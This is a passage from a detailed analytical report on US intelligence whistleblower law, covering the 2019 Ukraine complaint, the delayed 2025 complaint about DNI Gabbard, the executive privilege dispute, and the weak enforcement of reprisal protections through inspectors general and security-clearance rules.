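In her law review essay *Interfering with the Watchman*, Coogle (2020) also separates the two questions. She takes no position on whether the complaint met the definition, but argues that the OLC broke the statutory process by overriding the inspector general, whose independence the procedure depends on.

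The earlier practice of forwarding even non-urgent complaints shows that a DNI was free to forward such a complaint, but not that the law required it. Klitenic argued that this complaint differed in kind from the earlier ones because it alleged no misconduct within the intelligence community and concerned no intelligence activity under the DNI's authority.

The OLC's reading also prevented the employee from contacting the committees directly. Klitenic wrote that employees could do so only about an urgent concern. Atkinson wrote that he considered himself bound by the determination, and he suggested to the committee that it "may reflect a gap in the law".

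### What freed the complaint

No judge could order Maguire to forward the complaint, so its release depended on pressure from outside the procedure and on the President's consent.

Atkinson's notice came first, a week after the deadline passed. He sent it under a separate clause of his statute, which requires the ICIG to tell the committees about unresolved differences with the DNI. This was the only part of the law that worked as Congress had written it. The notice gave the committee an official finding that a credible complaint existed, a date and the name of the official who had it. Some of the committee's Democratic staff had a hint of the complaint because the whistleblower had contacted them before filing, but that private contact gave Schiff much less to act on than an inspector general's letter.

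The subpoena had less visible effect, and Schiff still had nothing six days after the committee issued it. But it put Maguire under a legal demand, made further delay riskier, and probably helped bring him to the public hearing on September 26. A *New York Times* article that the National Whistleblower Center reproduces describes Maguire as brokering a compromise under pressure from Schiff.

Until September 18, the public did not know what the complaint alleged or whom it concerned, and Atkinson was forbidden to say more. Reporters revealed its subject with the help of former officials who were willing to talk, which the lawful channel had been unable to do. Within a week of the *Post*'s report, the allegation about Ukraine was the main political story in the country and the House had begun an impeachment inquiry.

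Trump then chose to release the material. In its October reply, the OLC said the notice started "an accommodation process with Congress that led directly to" that decision. That account is fair, but it leaves out the press and the threat of impeachment. For the first nine days after the notice, when the committee had only Atkinson's letters and its own subpoena, the administration neither handed over the complaint nor hinted at its subject. It is hard to be sure, but without the newspaper stories the most likely outcome was a long negotiation over privilege, with the committee arguing for a document it could not describe.

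The complaint also had unusual advantages. A dozen people had listened to the call, others had heard about it from them, and any reader could understand the allegation. A problem inside a small compartmented program would have far fewer witnesses and would be much harder for a reporter to confirm or explain.

### Atkinson's dismissal and the change in the law

The House impeached Trump in December 2019, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020. In April, Trump dismissed Atkinson. Barr defended the dismissal in a television interview on April 9, saying that Atkinson had taken a "fairly narrow statute" about wrongdoing by intelligence personnel and tried to turn it into a license to explore anything in the government. In a letter, the House Intelligence and Judiciary Committees (2020) asked the Justice Department's watchdogs to examine Barr's remarks, calling the remarks misleading and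 the firing retaliatory. The committees cited Democratic senators Dianne Feinstein and Mark Warner, who had written that Atkinson never ignored the department's guidance.

Barr's objection about the scope of the statute was legally reasonable, and the OLC had argued it well, but the documents of September 2019 don't show that Atkinson defied anyone. He disagreed in writing, kept the subject of the complaint secret when Maguire refused permission to reveal it, and took the dispute to the committees under a clause that required him to.

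Congress later removed much of the basis for the OLC's position by letting only inspectors general decide what is an urgent concern and by dropping the phrase about the DNI's responsibility and authority. The first change matters more, because Engel had written in 2019 that the result would have been the same under the general statute on inspectors general, which lacked that phrase. He reasoned that a diplomatic call was not an intelligence activity of any kind. Congress kept the words "intelligence activity" and "funding, administration, or operation", so his main argument about their meaning survives, but now only an inspector general can apply it to block a complaint.

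Klitenic's other argument is still available. If an employee filed the same complaint today and the ICIG found it urgent, the DNI could no longer say that it did not meet the definition, but could still say that it contained privileged communications and wait for the White House to decide. Even Atkinson excluded delays for a classification review or for "asserting appropriate privileges" when he described the gap in the law.

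### The 2026 documents

The dispute resumed on April 13, 2026, when the House Intelligence Committee released transcripts of Atkinson's closed-door testimony from September 19 and October 4, 2019 (*Chairman Crawford Releases Transcripts from 2019 Hearings with Former ICIG Michael Atkinson*, 2026). The same day, ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026) published records of Atkinson's inquiry and accused him of helping to manufacture a false case against the President.

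The central accusation, that Atkinson relied on second-hand evidence, is true, and the OLC had said so in the first pages of its September 2019 opinion. Whether this was a fault depends on the standard he had to apply. House Republicans McCarthy, Nunes and Jordan (2019) pointed out that the ICIG's May 2018 complaint form said employees needed reliable first-hand information for the ICIG to find them credible, and the 2026 release repeats that Atkinson's office then changed the form. But the legal standard came from the statute, which required only that a complaint "appears credible". Johnson, Grassley and Lee, in *Letter to the Hon. Michael Atkinson, Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, also quote a statement from Atkinson's office that it had rejected no urgent concern for lack of first-hand knowledge since he became Inspector General.

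The release shows more clearly how thin the inquiry was. Atkinson's staff interviewed four people: the whistleblower, a colleague who had been a source for the complaint, and two character references. The colleague told them that he or she would not have got from "point A to Z" as the whistleblower had after reading the record of the call. Atkinson testified that he had not investigated whether the alleged acts "actually took place". Maguire had defended the work in 2019, telling the House committee that Atkinson had been thorough within his 14 days and that he had "no reason to doubt" him (transcript in CNN 2019). Two weeks is a short time to meet even the low bar of "appears credible", but Atkinson knew from the start that a record of the call existed. He could have asked for it, and a refusal would have been worth reporting to the committees.

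The most damaging new detail is that when investigators asked who else knew about the disclosure, the whistleblower did not mention having alerted Democratic staff on the House committee. The whistleblower told Atkinson's office only in October, after the press had reported the contact. The complaint form did not disclose it either, according to the Washington Examiner's *Whistleblower contacted Democrats before filing Trump complaint that led to first impeachment* (2026). An inspector general weighing credibility would want to know about the contact, but it has less bearing on whether the account of the call was accurate, which readers can check against the record the White House released. The Justice Department reviewed the allegations and found "no campaign finance violation". The House committees said that their own investigation had confirmed the whistleblower's account.

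The 2026 release states that Atkinson ignored both the Justice Department and Maguire when he notified the House committee on September 9, and that he then sent the complaint to Congress. The first claim conflicts with the administration's own letters from 2019. Klitenic wrote four days after the notice that Atkinson had sent it "after consulting with the ODNI", and Engel wrote in October that Maguire had supported it. Maguire's office sent the complaint itself to the committee.

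On April 15 the DNI's office sent the Justice Department a criminal referral about "one or more former employees" and their part in the impeachment, a spokesperson told the Washington Examiner (*ODNI files criminal referrals for ex-inspector general and whistleblower*, 2026). A referral asks prosecutors to look into a matter and is not a charge. The wording Fox News reviewed refers to "possible criminal activity" in the circumstances described in Atkinson's two briefings. KEYT reported that when Gabbard was asked which laws might have been broken, she left that to the department's lawyers. Warner (2026), in *Warner Statement on Gabbard's Criminal Referral of Lawful Whistleblower*, called the referral an apparent act of retaliation. Himes (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee, predicted that it would fail in court but would discourage future whistleblowers from trusting the law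 to protect them, and he suspected that this was its purpose.

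## The 2025 complaint about the Director of National Intelligence

In May 2025 an intelligence employee filed a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI. The acting ICIG, Tamara Johnson, decided that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true. The complaint avoided the obstacle that had stopped the 2019 complaint, because since 2022 nobody else in the executive branch has had the power to overrule such a decision. But no member of Congress saw it until February 2, 2026. Johnson had not found the complaint credible, so the employee's route to Congress was to contact the intelligence committees directly. That requires a security direction from the DNI, who was the subject of the complaint.

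### Eight months without a direction

The fullest chronology is in a February 2026 letter to Gabbard's general counsel from the employee's lawyers at the nonprofit Whistleblower Aid (2026). The employee first approached the ICIG in mid-April 2025 with a one-page account and completed the filing on May 21. The complaint alleged that someone had restricted the distribution of a highly classified intelligence report "for political purposes". It also alleged that an intelligence agency's lawyers had failed, again for political reasons, to report a potential crime to the Justice Department.

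Johnson finished her review on June 4 but could not tell whether the allegations appeared credible. Her office informed the employee on June 6. The same day, the employee gave notice of their intent to contact the committees and asked for the DNI's direction, and Johnson's counsel sent the request to Gabbard's acting general counsel. Johnson's counsel then asked about it at least once a month.

On June 9, after receiving new evidence, Johnson decided that the first allegation did not appear credible. She still couldn't assess the second. The lawyers say their client did not learn of this until February 2026, although the law requires the inspector general to tell an employee about each action within three days. Johnson's successor, Christopher Fox, later confirmed that the new finding didn't affect the employee's right to go to the committees.

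Fox, a former aide in Gabbard's office, was sworn in as ICIG on October 16. He wrote to the committees that he had raised the missing direction with Gabbard on December 4, and that on January 30 she gave final approval to send the complaint to Congress. The Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for 'political purposes'* (2026) quotes his letter at length. On February 2, the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that the complaint existed, and the first members of the Gang of Eight read it.

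Accounts of the delay differ because they start from different dates. Congress got the complaint 257 days (about eight and a half months) after the employee completed it and 241 days after the request for a direction. Most press reports use the second period, which they give as "eight months". Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, wrote that the employee had filed "over nine months earlier in May 2025", but nine months fits the first approach in April rather than the completed filing.

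### Gabbard's account and her critics'

Gabbard responded in a long social media post on February 7. She wrote that she had known about the complaint since June but thought the matter had ended when the inspector general found it not credible. She said she learned only in December that she had to do anything more, and then took "immediate action", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. She added that she had never possessed the complaint and first saw it about two weeks before her post, the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint* reported. Fox gave the same explanation in his letter, writing that Gabbard told him in December that her previous acting general counsel "had never informed her of the outstanding requirement". He also blamed the complexity of the classified material, the government shutdown that autumn and the change of inspectors general.

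Warner called the delay "an effort to try to bury this whistleblower complaint" and said the law required Gabbard to send the complaint within 21 days (Klepper, Associated Press, 2026, *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took*). Gabbard answered that the limit covers only complaints that are both urgent and credible. She was probably right about that, although the statute is loosely worded.

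Warner and Himes made a stronger argument in a February 24 letter, reproduced in *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). They pointed out that the DNI must provide a security direction even when the inspector general does not find a complaint credible. Gabbard's defense doesn't rebut this, because the direct route exists for such complaints. Johnson had also rejected only one of the two allegations.

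The general counsel, Jack Dever, answered that the law sets no timeline for a security direction. The employee's lawyers conceded that he might be "technically correct" but said no reasonable person would think the DNI could take forever. They accused Gabbard of deliberate obstruction.

The public evidence doesn't settle whether Gabbard knew about the request before December. Johnson's office sent it to the acting general counsel, who may well have kept it from her. But the lawyers addressed a second request to Gabbard on November 21, sending it through the ICIG with copies to both committees. Warner also told reporters that the Gang of Eight needed "six months of negotiation" with her to get the complaint, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). He gave no dates, but that would mean the talks began around August. By her own account, Gabbard learned what was needed at the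 December meeting, and she then took another 57 days to approve the release.

Even if Gabbard's account is accurate, one lawyer on her staff held up a complaint about her for six months by not mentioning it. That lawyer may have had a conflict of interest, because the Associated Press reported that the second allegation concerned Gabbard's own general counsel's office. But Fox's letter refers only to "the responsible IC element's Office of General Counsel", which could mean another agency's lawyers.

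Some critics suspect interference inside the ICIG's office. On May 9, after the employee's first approach but before the filing was complete, Gabbard placed an adviser, Dennis Kirk, in the office. He continued to report to her. The Freedom of the Press Foundation called this a conflict of interest that might explain the delay. Gabbard's press secretary said that Kirk was part of a transition team and had found "intentional politicization" in the office. The lawyers list his appointment in their chronology but don't allege that he handled the complaint. The delay seems to have arisen mainly among Gabbard's own staff, since the ICIG's office kept asking for the direction.

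### What the Gang of Eight could read

Fox's staff carried the complaint by hand to the Gang of Eight, who had to return it after reading and could not take notes. Fox wrote that the underlying intelligence report was the most sensitive his office had ever received with an urgent concern. Only one earlier complaint, in 2020, had to be delivered by hand.

The copy was heavily redacted, which Warner said made the allegations hard to evaluate. The Republican chairs of the intelligence committees, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Rick Crawford, read it and dismissed the complaint as not credible. Cotton attributed it to political opposition to the administration. Andrew Bakaj, the employee's lawyer, who had also represented the 2019 whistleblower, replied that nobody could fairly reach that conclusion from such a heavily redacted text. The redactions would make it just as hard for Democrats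 to conclude that the allegations were true.

Fox doubted the complaint. He thought the employee could not have known why someone had limited the report's distribution and had only speculated about the motive. He wrote that he would probably not have called the allegations an urgent concern, but felt bound by Johnson's lawful decision. The 2022 amendment protected the complaint from the DNI and the Justice Department, but if the employee had filed six months later, Fox would have decided whether it was an urgent concern.

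Gabbard's office maintained that delivering the complaint to the Gang of Eight met its obligations to Congress. But the statute lets an employee contact the intelligence committees, which have many more members, and this employee still had no direction on how to do so. Whistleblower Aid complained on February 3 that Gabbard had given instructions to the ICIG but none to the employee or the lawyers. Bakaj, who said he was eligible for Top Secret access, asked to be read in. He also said he would offer the committees an unclassified briefing if no direction came by February 6.

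Dever warned that Bakaj or his client could break the law by revealing classified material, even inadvertently. He wrote that the employee could tell Congress about the complaint's existence but not its contents. The lawyers replied that he had confused the right to disclose a complaint's existence with the separate right to submit the complaint itself, and the statute supports them.

The two sides also disagree about why the complaint became so hard to share. Gabbard blamed the employee for putting highly sensitive intelligence in it instead of just referring to the report. According to the lawyers, the original page contained no compartmented information, and the ICIG's investigators later asked for the evidence and explained how to submit it. If the lawyers are right, the original complaint could have gone to Congress fairly easily, and the employee's cooperation with the investigation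 made it much harder to send.

### The claim of executive privilege

After reading the complaint, members of the Gang of Eight asked for the intelligence report behind it. Gabbard's office replied that it could not supply the unredacted report "due to the assertion of executive privilege".

This privilege normally protects the private deliberations and communications of the President and his senior advisers, so they can speak frankly. The Supreme Court recognized it in *United States v. Nixon* (1974) but ruled that the need for evidence in a criminal trial outweighed it. Presidents have also claimed a broader right to withhold military and diplomatic secrets from Congress, and most of those disputes are settled by negotiation.

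The document, as the press has described it, does not seem to be presidential advice. Nextgov/FCW's *Gabbard's office denies wrongdoing amid scrutiny over whistleblower complaint* (2026) summarizes reports that the NSA had intercepted a call in which two foreigners discussed someone close to President Trump, and that part of the discussion involved Iran. The *Guardian*, citing Bakaj, reported that Gabbard took a paper copy to the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and told the NSA not to publish its report. Neither Nextgov/FCW nor the Associated Press could confirm these accounts. Gabbard's spokesperson said that all her actions were within her legal authority, and Fox noted that there are many permissible reasons to limit the distribution of sensitive intelligence.

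If the reports are accurate, privilege might cover what Gabbard and Wiles said to each other, and so might justify some of the redactions in the complaint. It seems much less likely to cover a record of two foreigners talking. The broader claim about national security secrets would fit that record better, but Fox had written that the Gang of Eight would ordinarily receive intelligence this sensitive through oral briefings. The people asking for the report would therefore normally be told what was in it.

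Warner and Himes called the refusal unprecedented and said intelligence agencies had long given such reports to the committees. They also cited press reports, which they could not confirm, that the call concerned Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner. They argued that the privilege could not apply because Kushner was not a senior official. This is their weakest argument, because a call between foreigners would not become a presidential communication even if it concerned a cabinet secretary.

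They had better grounds for asking who had asserted the privilege, when and on what basis. The privilege belongs to the President, and Gabbard's office doesn't say in the sentence they quote that he had invoked it. Gabbard had written on February 7 that Fox had shared both the complaint and the "referenced intelligence" with lawmakers. Her account is hard to reconcile with the Democrats' letter, unless she meant a redacted version.

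### After February 2026

On February 11, the employee's lawyers threatened to sue if no direction arrived within two days. A suit would have faced the statute's bar on judicial review, and none appears to have been filed. As of the Democrats' letter of February 24, the employee had received no direction and the Gang of Eight had received no report. Nothing made public since appears to show that either has changed.

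Gabbard resigned in late May. Bill Pulte served as acting DNI from June until the Senate confirmed Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor and former financial regulator, 51 to 47 on July 28, according to Xinhua's *U.S. Senate confirms Jay Clayton as new intelligence chief* (2026). The complaint does not concern Clayton, who must now provide a direction if the employee still wants to meet the committees. In written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026), he promised to work with his general counsel to make sure the office carried out its statutory duties.

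Fox was still the ICIG in May 2026. His office received seven urgent concern submissions in the six months to March, according to the Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026). Any employee whose complaint the office does not find credible will need a security direction too.

### A different step from 2019

| | 2019 complaint | 2025 complaint |
|---|---|---|
| ICIG's finding | Credible and urgent | Urgent if true; one allegation not credible, the other not assessed |
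| Step that failed | The acting DNI did not forward the complaint | The DNI did not give the employee a security direction |
| Main reason given | The OLC said it was not an urgent concern | Gabbard said her staff had not told her of the requirement |
| Time from filing to Congress | 44 days | 257 days |
| What Congress received | A declassified complaint, which the House committee published | A heavily redacted copy for eight members to read and return |

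In 2019 the ICIG formally notified the committees a week after the DNI's deadline passed. Johnson's office had no such deadline to cite in 2025, and the published accounts describe monthly inquiries to Gabbard's lawyers rather than a formal notice to Congress.

Press coverage probably did less to release the second complaint than the first. The Freedom of the Press Foundation credits front-page articles, and The Daily Beast's *Tulsi Gabbard Whistleblower Hits Her With Ultimatum Over Secret Complaint* (2026) dates Gabbard's instructions to February 2, the day the story broke. But Fox wrote in his letter that she gave her approval three days earlier. Reporters may already have been asking questions by then, and the earlier date rests on Fox's word, since he wrote the letter on the day of the story. Still, his December meeting with Gabbard most likely got the complaint moving, backed by private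 pressure from lawmakers.

Publicity also achieved less than in 2019, when a Democratic chair could subpoena the acting DNI. In 2026 Republicans led both committees and supported Gabbard, so Warner and Himes could only write letters.

The Senate intelligence committee's fiscal 2027 bill would address the failure in this case by giving inspectors general seven days to provide security guidance. Under that rule, the employee would have had instructions by June 13, 2025. Johnson's office was already asking for them every month, so it would have had good reason to comply. The inspector general might still need help from the agency that produced the intelligence to decide how to share it safely. The employee could have met the committees that summer, but the White House could still have claimed privilege over the report.

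## What protects a whistleblower from punishment

The ICWPA gave intelligence employees a way to take serious problems to Congress, but it did not prohibit punishing them for using it. Perry (2014), in *Intelligence Whistleblower Protections*, notes that an employee who suffered reprisal could only report it to the committees as a new complaint, through the same procedure. Most other federal employees could instead take a reprisal claim to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which can order reinstatement and back pay, and then to a federal appeals court.

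Laws now prohibit reprisal against intelligence employees too, but in most cases the head of the employee's own agency still decides what happens after an investigator finds a violation.

### The rules added since 1998

In 2010 Congress banned reprisals for complaints to the newly created Intelligence Community Inspector General (ICIG), unless the employee knew the complaint was false or made it with willful disregard for the truth. Congress didn't specify how the ban would be enforced.

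President Barack Obama filled part of that gap in October 2012 with Presidential Policy Directive 19. Aftergood (2012), in *Obama Issues Directive on Intelligence Community Whistleblowers*, attributes the directive to Congress's continuing failure to extend the Whistleblower Protection Act to intelligence staff. The White House's *Protecting Whistleblowers with Access to Classified Information* (2012), the text of the directive, forbids officials to use an employee's job or security clearance to punish a protected disclosure. It also tells agencies to set up reviews by their inspectors general and lets employees appeal to a panel of outside inspectors general.

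The directive protected contact with Congress only when an employee followed the 1998 procedure, and it did not mention contractors. DeVine notes that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave contractors' lack of protection as a reason for taking classified documents to the press in 2013.

In July 2014, Congress put most of the directive, which a later president could have withdrawn, into law through the intelligence authorization act for fiscal 2014. Section 3234 of title 50 bans reprisals affecting jobs, and section 3341(j) bans those affecting security clearances. Congress extended both sections to contractors' employees in January 2018 and wrote the outside panels into law in December 2019. In 2022 it expanded the ban on job reprisals to cover threats of reprisal.

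### Whom the laws protect, and for telling whom

The job law, in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, protects staff and contractors at the CIA, the DNI's office, the NSA and three other Pentagon intelligence agencies, along with any other unit the President designates as mainly doing intelligence work. It excludes the FBI, which has its own system, and employees in confidential or policymaking posts. The clearance law covers staff and contractors of any executive agency. A separate statute protects what members of the armed forces tell any member of Congress or inspector general, though DeVine notes that it provides no procedure for handling secrets.

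To get this protection, an employee must reasonably believe that her information shows lawbreaking, mismanagement, serious waste of money, abuse of authority, or a specific and substantial threat to the public's health or safety, even if she turns out to be wrong. She doesn't need an urgent concern. She is still protected if she reports the problem aloud, as part of her normal duties, or to a supervisor who took part in it.

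An employee is protected from job reprisals for reporting to supervisors in her chain of command or with responsibility for the subject, the agency head, the relevant inspectors general, the Director of National Intelligence, or the intelligence committees and their members. The list does not include journalists or the Armed Services committees, although those committees oversee much of the Pentagon's secret work. The Project On Government Oversight's *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers* urges Congress to let employees go directly to any committee with jurisdiction.

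The disclosure must also be "lawful". An engineer who describes a secret program to a committee aide over an unsecured phone could lose her protection, even if the aide was the right person to tell. The employee who complained about Gabbard in 2025 faced a similar risk. If the employee had gone to the committees without a security direction, the DNI's office could have argued that the disclosure was unlawful.

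The clearance law has a narrower list of recipients. As printed in the U.S. Code, it protects reports to superiors, the DNI and inspectors general, but it expressly protects contact with the intelligence committees only when that contact follows the 1998 procedure. Another clause provides that the law's ban on retaliation does not authorize action against someone who lawfully informs Congress, but that is weaker than prohibiting such action. An NSA employee who went to a member of the House intelligence committee outside the procedure would therefore have express protection for her job but not for the clearance she needs to do it.

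Both laws also exempt dismissals made under one of several special powers, such as the CIA director's power to dismiss an employee "in the interest of the United States", if the agency notifies the intelligence committees within 30 days. The exception doesn't require the notice to mention that the employee had filed a complaint. The 2012 directive was stricter because the senior official had to determine personally that the agency couldn't use ordinary dismissal procedures without harming national security.

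### A reprisal claim, step by step

Suppose an NSA engineer reports dangerous software to the agency's inspector general, and her manager then demotes her. She first files a reprisal complaint with an inspector general, who has to establish that she made a protected disclosure, that the agency took action against her, and that the disclosure was a "contributing factor" in that action, even if it was not the main reason.

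The NSA can still win by showing that it would have demoted her anyway, perhaps because her work was already poor. For a demotion, the agency must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard. An inspector general who finds reprisal can recommend that the agency restore her position and pay, but can't order it.

If the NSA revokes her clearance instead, she has 90 days to appeal within the agency. An inspector general investigates and normally reports to the agency head within 180 days. In this case, the agency has to show only that it would more likely than not have revoked the clearance anyway, and whoever decides the appeal must give "the utmost deference" to the agency's assessment of the threat to national security. The agency can therefore defend a claim that she has become careless with secrets much more easily than a claim that she writes bad code.

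| | Reprisal through the job | Reprisal through the clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Proof the agency needs for its defense | Clear and convincing evidence | More likely than not, with "utmost deference" on the security threat |
| Direct contact with an intelligence committee | Expressly protected if lawful | Expressly protected only through the 1998 procedure |
| Limit on compensatory damages | None stated in the statute | $300,000 |
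| Further appeal to the DNI | None in the statute | Within 60 days of the agency's final decision |

Once a whistleblower has a final decision, she can ask the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (ICIG) for an external review panel. The ICIG's 2020 *External Review Panel Procedures* give her 60 days to apply. The ICIG looks for new evidence, or for signs of a serious factual or legal error or basic unfairness, and may refuse to convene a panel. The ICIG normally chairs the panel, and a computer picks two inspectors general from other agencies to join. The panel can review the existing file or gather its own evidence.

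The panel has 270 days to finish and can only recommend a remedy. Under section 3236 of the U.S. Code, the agency head must give the recommendation "full consideration" and report within 90 days on what he or she has done. The DNI must notify the President if the agency head doesn't report, but not if the agency head rejects the recommendation. If there is one round of document requests and everyone takes the full time allowed, the engineer would wait about 16 months from her request to the agency head's answer, on top of the time taken by the original investigation.

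A whistleblower with a job claim can't go to the panel until she has exhausted her agency's own process, so an inspector general who never decides can keep her from appealing. The Daily Beast reported that this happened to a CIA officer who sued under the alias James Pars. He alleged that his superiors cut short his posting in a war zone after he complained that his chief was taking staff on unnecessary trips through areas under rocket fire. When he sued in December 2016, the CIA's inspector general had held his reprisal complaint for about 630 days without ruling on it. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case because the 2012 directive creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

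### The case against George Ellard

The first external review panel investigated George Ellard, who had been the NSA's inspector general for about nine years. Ellard was a prominent critic of Snowden, who had cited the prosecution of Thomas Drake, an earlier NSA whistleblower, as a reason not to trust official channels. In 2014 Ellard said that Snowden "could have come to me" and would have had the same protections as other NSA staff.

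According to The Daily Beast, an NSA employee had reported wasteful spending on a conference and accused Ellard of retaliating by denying him a job in the inspector general's investigations office. The Defense Department's inspector general investigated but could not substantiate the accusation. The employee appealed to the ICIG, Charles McCullough, who convened a panel but stepped aside because Ellard had once been his boss. Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, chaired the panel, which included his counterparts from the CIA and the Treasury.

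The Project On Government Oversight's *NSA Watchdog Removed for Whistleblower Retaliation*, which broke the story, reported that the three reviewers interviewed witnesses and weighed the evidence for themselves. In May 2016, after eight months, they found that Ellard had retaliated. The NSA's director, Admiral Mike Rogers, put Ellard on leave and proposed to dismiss him, as Government Executive's *Why the NSA Inspector General Lost His Job (and Wants It Back)* (2016) also reported. Rogers reportedly gave the whistleblower his job back, but the Project On Government Oversight could not establish what remedy Rogers had ordered.

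Ellard appealed to the Secretary of Defense, Ash Carter, who left office in January 2017 without deciding. An assistant secretary's office then reviewed the case and rejected the panel's finding. The Libertarian Institute's *The Curious Case Of Ex-NSA Inspector General George Ellard* (2017) quotes Ellard's lawyer, Terrence O'Donnell, as saying the office had concluded that Ellard played no part in the hiring decision. It called the panel's evidence of a motive "so circumstantial and speculative that it lacks probity". In July 2017 the Pentagon confirmed that the NSA still employed Ellard. O'Donnell said Ellard was on the faculty of the National War College.

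Neither the panel's report nor the Pentagon's memorandum is public, so outsiders can't judge who was right. Two of the three reviews favored Ellard, but both came from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The panel, made up of experienced investigators, was the only reviewer from outside the department. The 2012 directive let the panel recommend a remedy for the victim but set no procedure for disciplining the person who retaliated. Ellard's punishment therefore depended on an ordinary personnel appeal, in which the department could reject the panel's conclusion.

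The case also seems to have reduced support for the panels among inspectors general. Irvin McCullough, an investigator at the nonprofit Government Accountability Project and the former ICIG's son, told The Daily Beast that inspectors general had expected the first case to involve a manager and disliked seeing one of their own as its subject.

### How often reprisal claims succeed

The most detailed public figures come from a review that the ICIG's office never finished. In late 2016, six inspectors began examining how six intelligence agencies had handled reprisal complaints since 2010. The Daily Beast obtained the inspectors' figures but gave no separate numbers for the last three agencies, so they are combined here.

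| Agency | Reprisal complaints, 2010–2016 | Investigated | Upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | 62 | 13 | 0 |
| NSA | 56 | 12 | 0 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | 50 | 19 | 1 |
| Other three agencies | 22 | 17 | 0 |
| Total | 190 | 61 | 1 |

The one successful complaint took 742 days, and a complaint from 2010 was still waiting for a ruling. The inspectors found that agencies were unsure what standard of proof to use and covered reprisal only briefly in their manuals. Inspectors general also had an incentive not to find reprisal, because their offices measured success largely by the money they saved, and a finding could cost the government back pay and legal fees.

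The acting ICIG, Wayne Stone, stopped the review in April 2017 after learning that one of the six inspectors was Pars, who was suing the CIA for reprisal at the time. This was a conflict of interest, and a former deputy ICIG, Rob Johnson, agreed that Pars should not have been on the team. But Johnson also said that one inspector could hardly have biased a report based on numbers that others could check, and some former officials suspected that Stone wanted to suppress the findings. A memo from the start of the review shows that the office's general counsel had pressed for a quick evaluation that would affirm that the 2012 directive was working.

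Only one of the 190 complaints succeeded, but some of the rest probably concerned ordinary disputes with a manager rather than reprisal. The CIA sent 21 of its 62 complaints to other offices, mostly the one for employment discrimination, and many of the 190 predate the directive. Still, if even one complaint in twenty had been justified, nine or ten should have succeeded. The agencies investigated only about a third of the complaints, so the low number of successes is poor evidence that reprisal was rare.

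Other parts of government also report low rates of substantiated reprisal. The Defense Department's inspector general closed nearly 1,400 reprisal cases in fiscal 2016 and substantiated about 3 percent, though that figure covers the whole department. The Washington Times (2023) reported one finding of reprisal among the 122 FBI cases the Justice Department handled in 2022. The ICIG's office had received some 18 appeals for external panel review by December 2016 and had convened only the Ellard panel.

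GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2020) has broader data on delays. Six intelligence inspectors general received 5,794 complaints of all kinds in fiscal 2017 and 2018 and opened 960 investigations. The average time to close a case ranged from 113 to 410 days across the six offices, and the 87 cases still open in August 2019 had been open for 589 days on average. In the reprisal files GAO examined, three of the six offices had not consistently documented that they kept complainants informed.

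Most of the offices have since made the changes GAO recommended, and the ICIG issued a new investigations manual in June 2024. GAO still lists as open its recommendation that the ICIG set time targets for investigations. Better procedures may have improved the results, but the public can't easily check. The ICIG must report each year on the panels' findings and the agencies' responses, but the law requires it to send the report only to the DNI and the intelligence committees.

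### Why the clearance matters most

Taking away a clearance can end a career without a formal dismissal for misconduct, because the employee can no longer do the work and other employers in the field also need people with clearances. A manager may only need to take the employee off a program's access list, which separates her from the evidence and from colleagues who could confirm it. The clearance law arguably forbids this as a reprisal, because it covers decisions about need-to-know, but the agency still benefits from the lower standard of proof.

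An agency can also suspend a clearance while it investigates. The law gives the employee no right to appeal a suspension of a year or less, or a longer one if the agency head certifies that the extra time is necessary to prevent imminent harm. She may keep her government job while she challenges a revocation, but only "to the extent practicable". A contractor's employee is in a weaker position, because the company may have no other work for her. If an authorized agency official orders the company to remove her and leaves it no choice, the company has not broken the law, though the official may have.

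Courts offer whistleblowers little help, largely because of the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job at a Navy submarine facility after the Navy denied him a clearance, citing his criminal record and past drinking. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board. According to the Justice Department's filing in the case, the board's presiding official wanted the Navy to prove the conduct had happened and show that its criteria were rationally related to national security.

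The Supreme Court held that the board had no authority to review the Navy's reasons. The board could check only whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had denied one, and whether Egan had received the procedures he was due. The Court left Congress free to change this rule, but when Congress banned revoking clearances in retaliation in 2014, it expressly declined to authorize judicial review of those revocations.

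Later courts have applied *Egan* to constitutional claims as well. Abdel Moniem Ali El-Ganayni lost his job at a nuclear laboratory after the Energy Department revoked his clearance, and he argued that the department was punishing him for his speech and religion. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of all his claims in 2010. To decide in such cases whether an agency would have revoked the clearance anyway, a judge has to examine the agency's security reasons, which *Egan* discourages. Some courts still check whether an agency followed its own procedures. FEDweek discusses this exception in connection with *Lee*, a more recent case in which another appeals court refused to review a revocation.

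### The agencies' case for discretion

Agencies have good reasons to want the final say over security clearances. A clearance is a prediction about whether someone will protect secrets, and a wrong guess can expose an agent or a weapon. Officials may have to act on a suspicion they couldn't prove in court, or on evidence that would reveal a source if disclosed. If filing a complaint made a clearance hard to revoke, an employee who expected to lose hers could protect it by complaining first.

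A 1995 executive order also gives employees some safeguards within the agency, according to a Justice Department brief. These include a written explanation as detailed as national security allows, a chance to reply, a lawyer, and an appeal to a panel of at least three people appointed by the agency head.

These arguments support letting an agency keep someone it distrusts away from secrets, but they are less persuasive as reasons to let the same agency decide whether it retaliated against that person and owes compensation. An independent judge with a clearance could award back pay and damages without restoring the person's access. The Project On Government Oversight wants an independent adjudicator who can grant relief, since inspectors general can only recommend it.

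### Keeping a name secret

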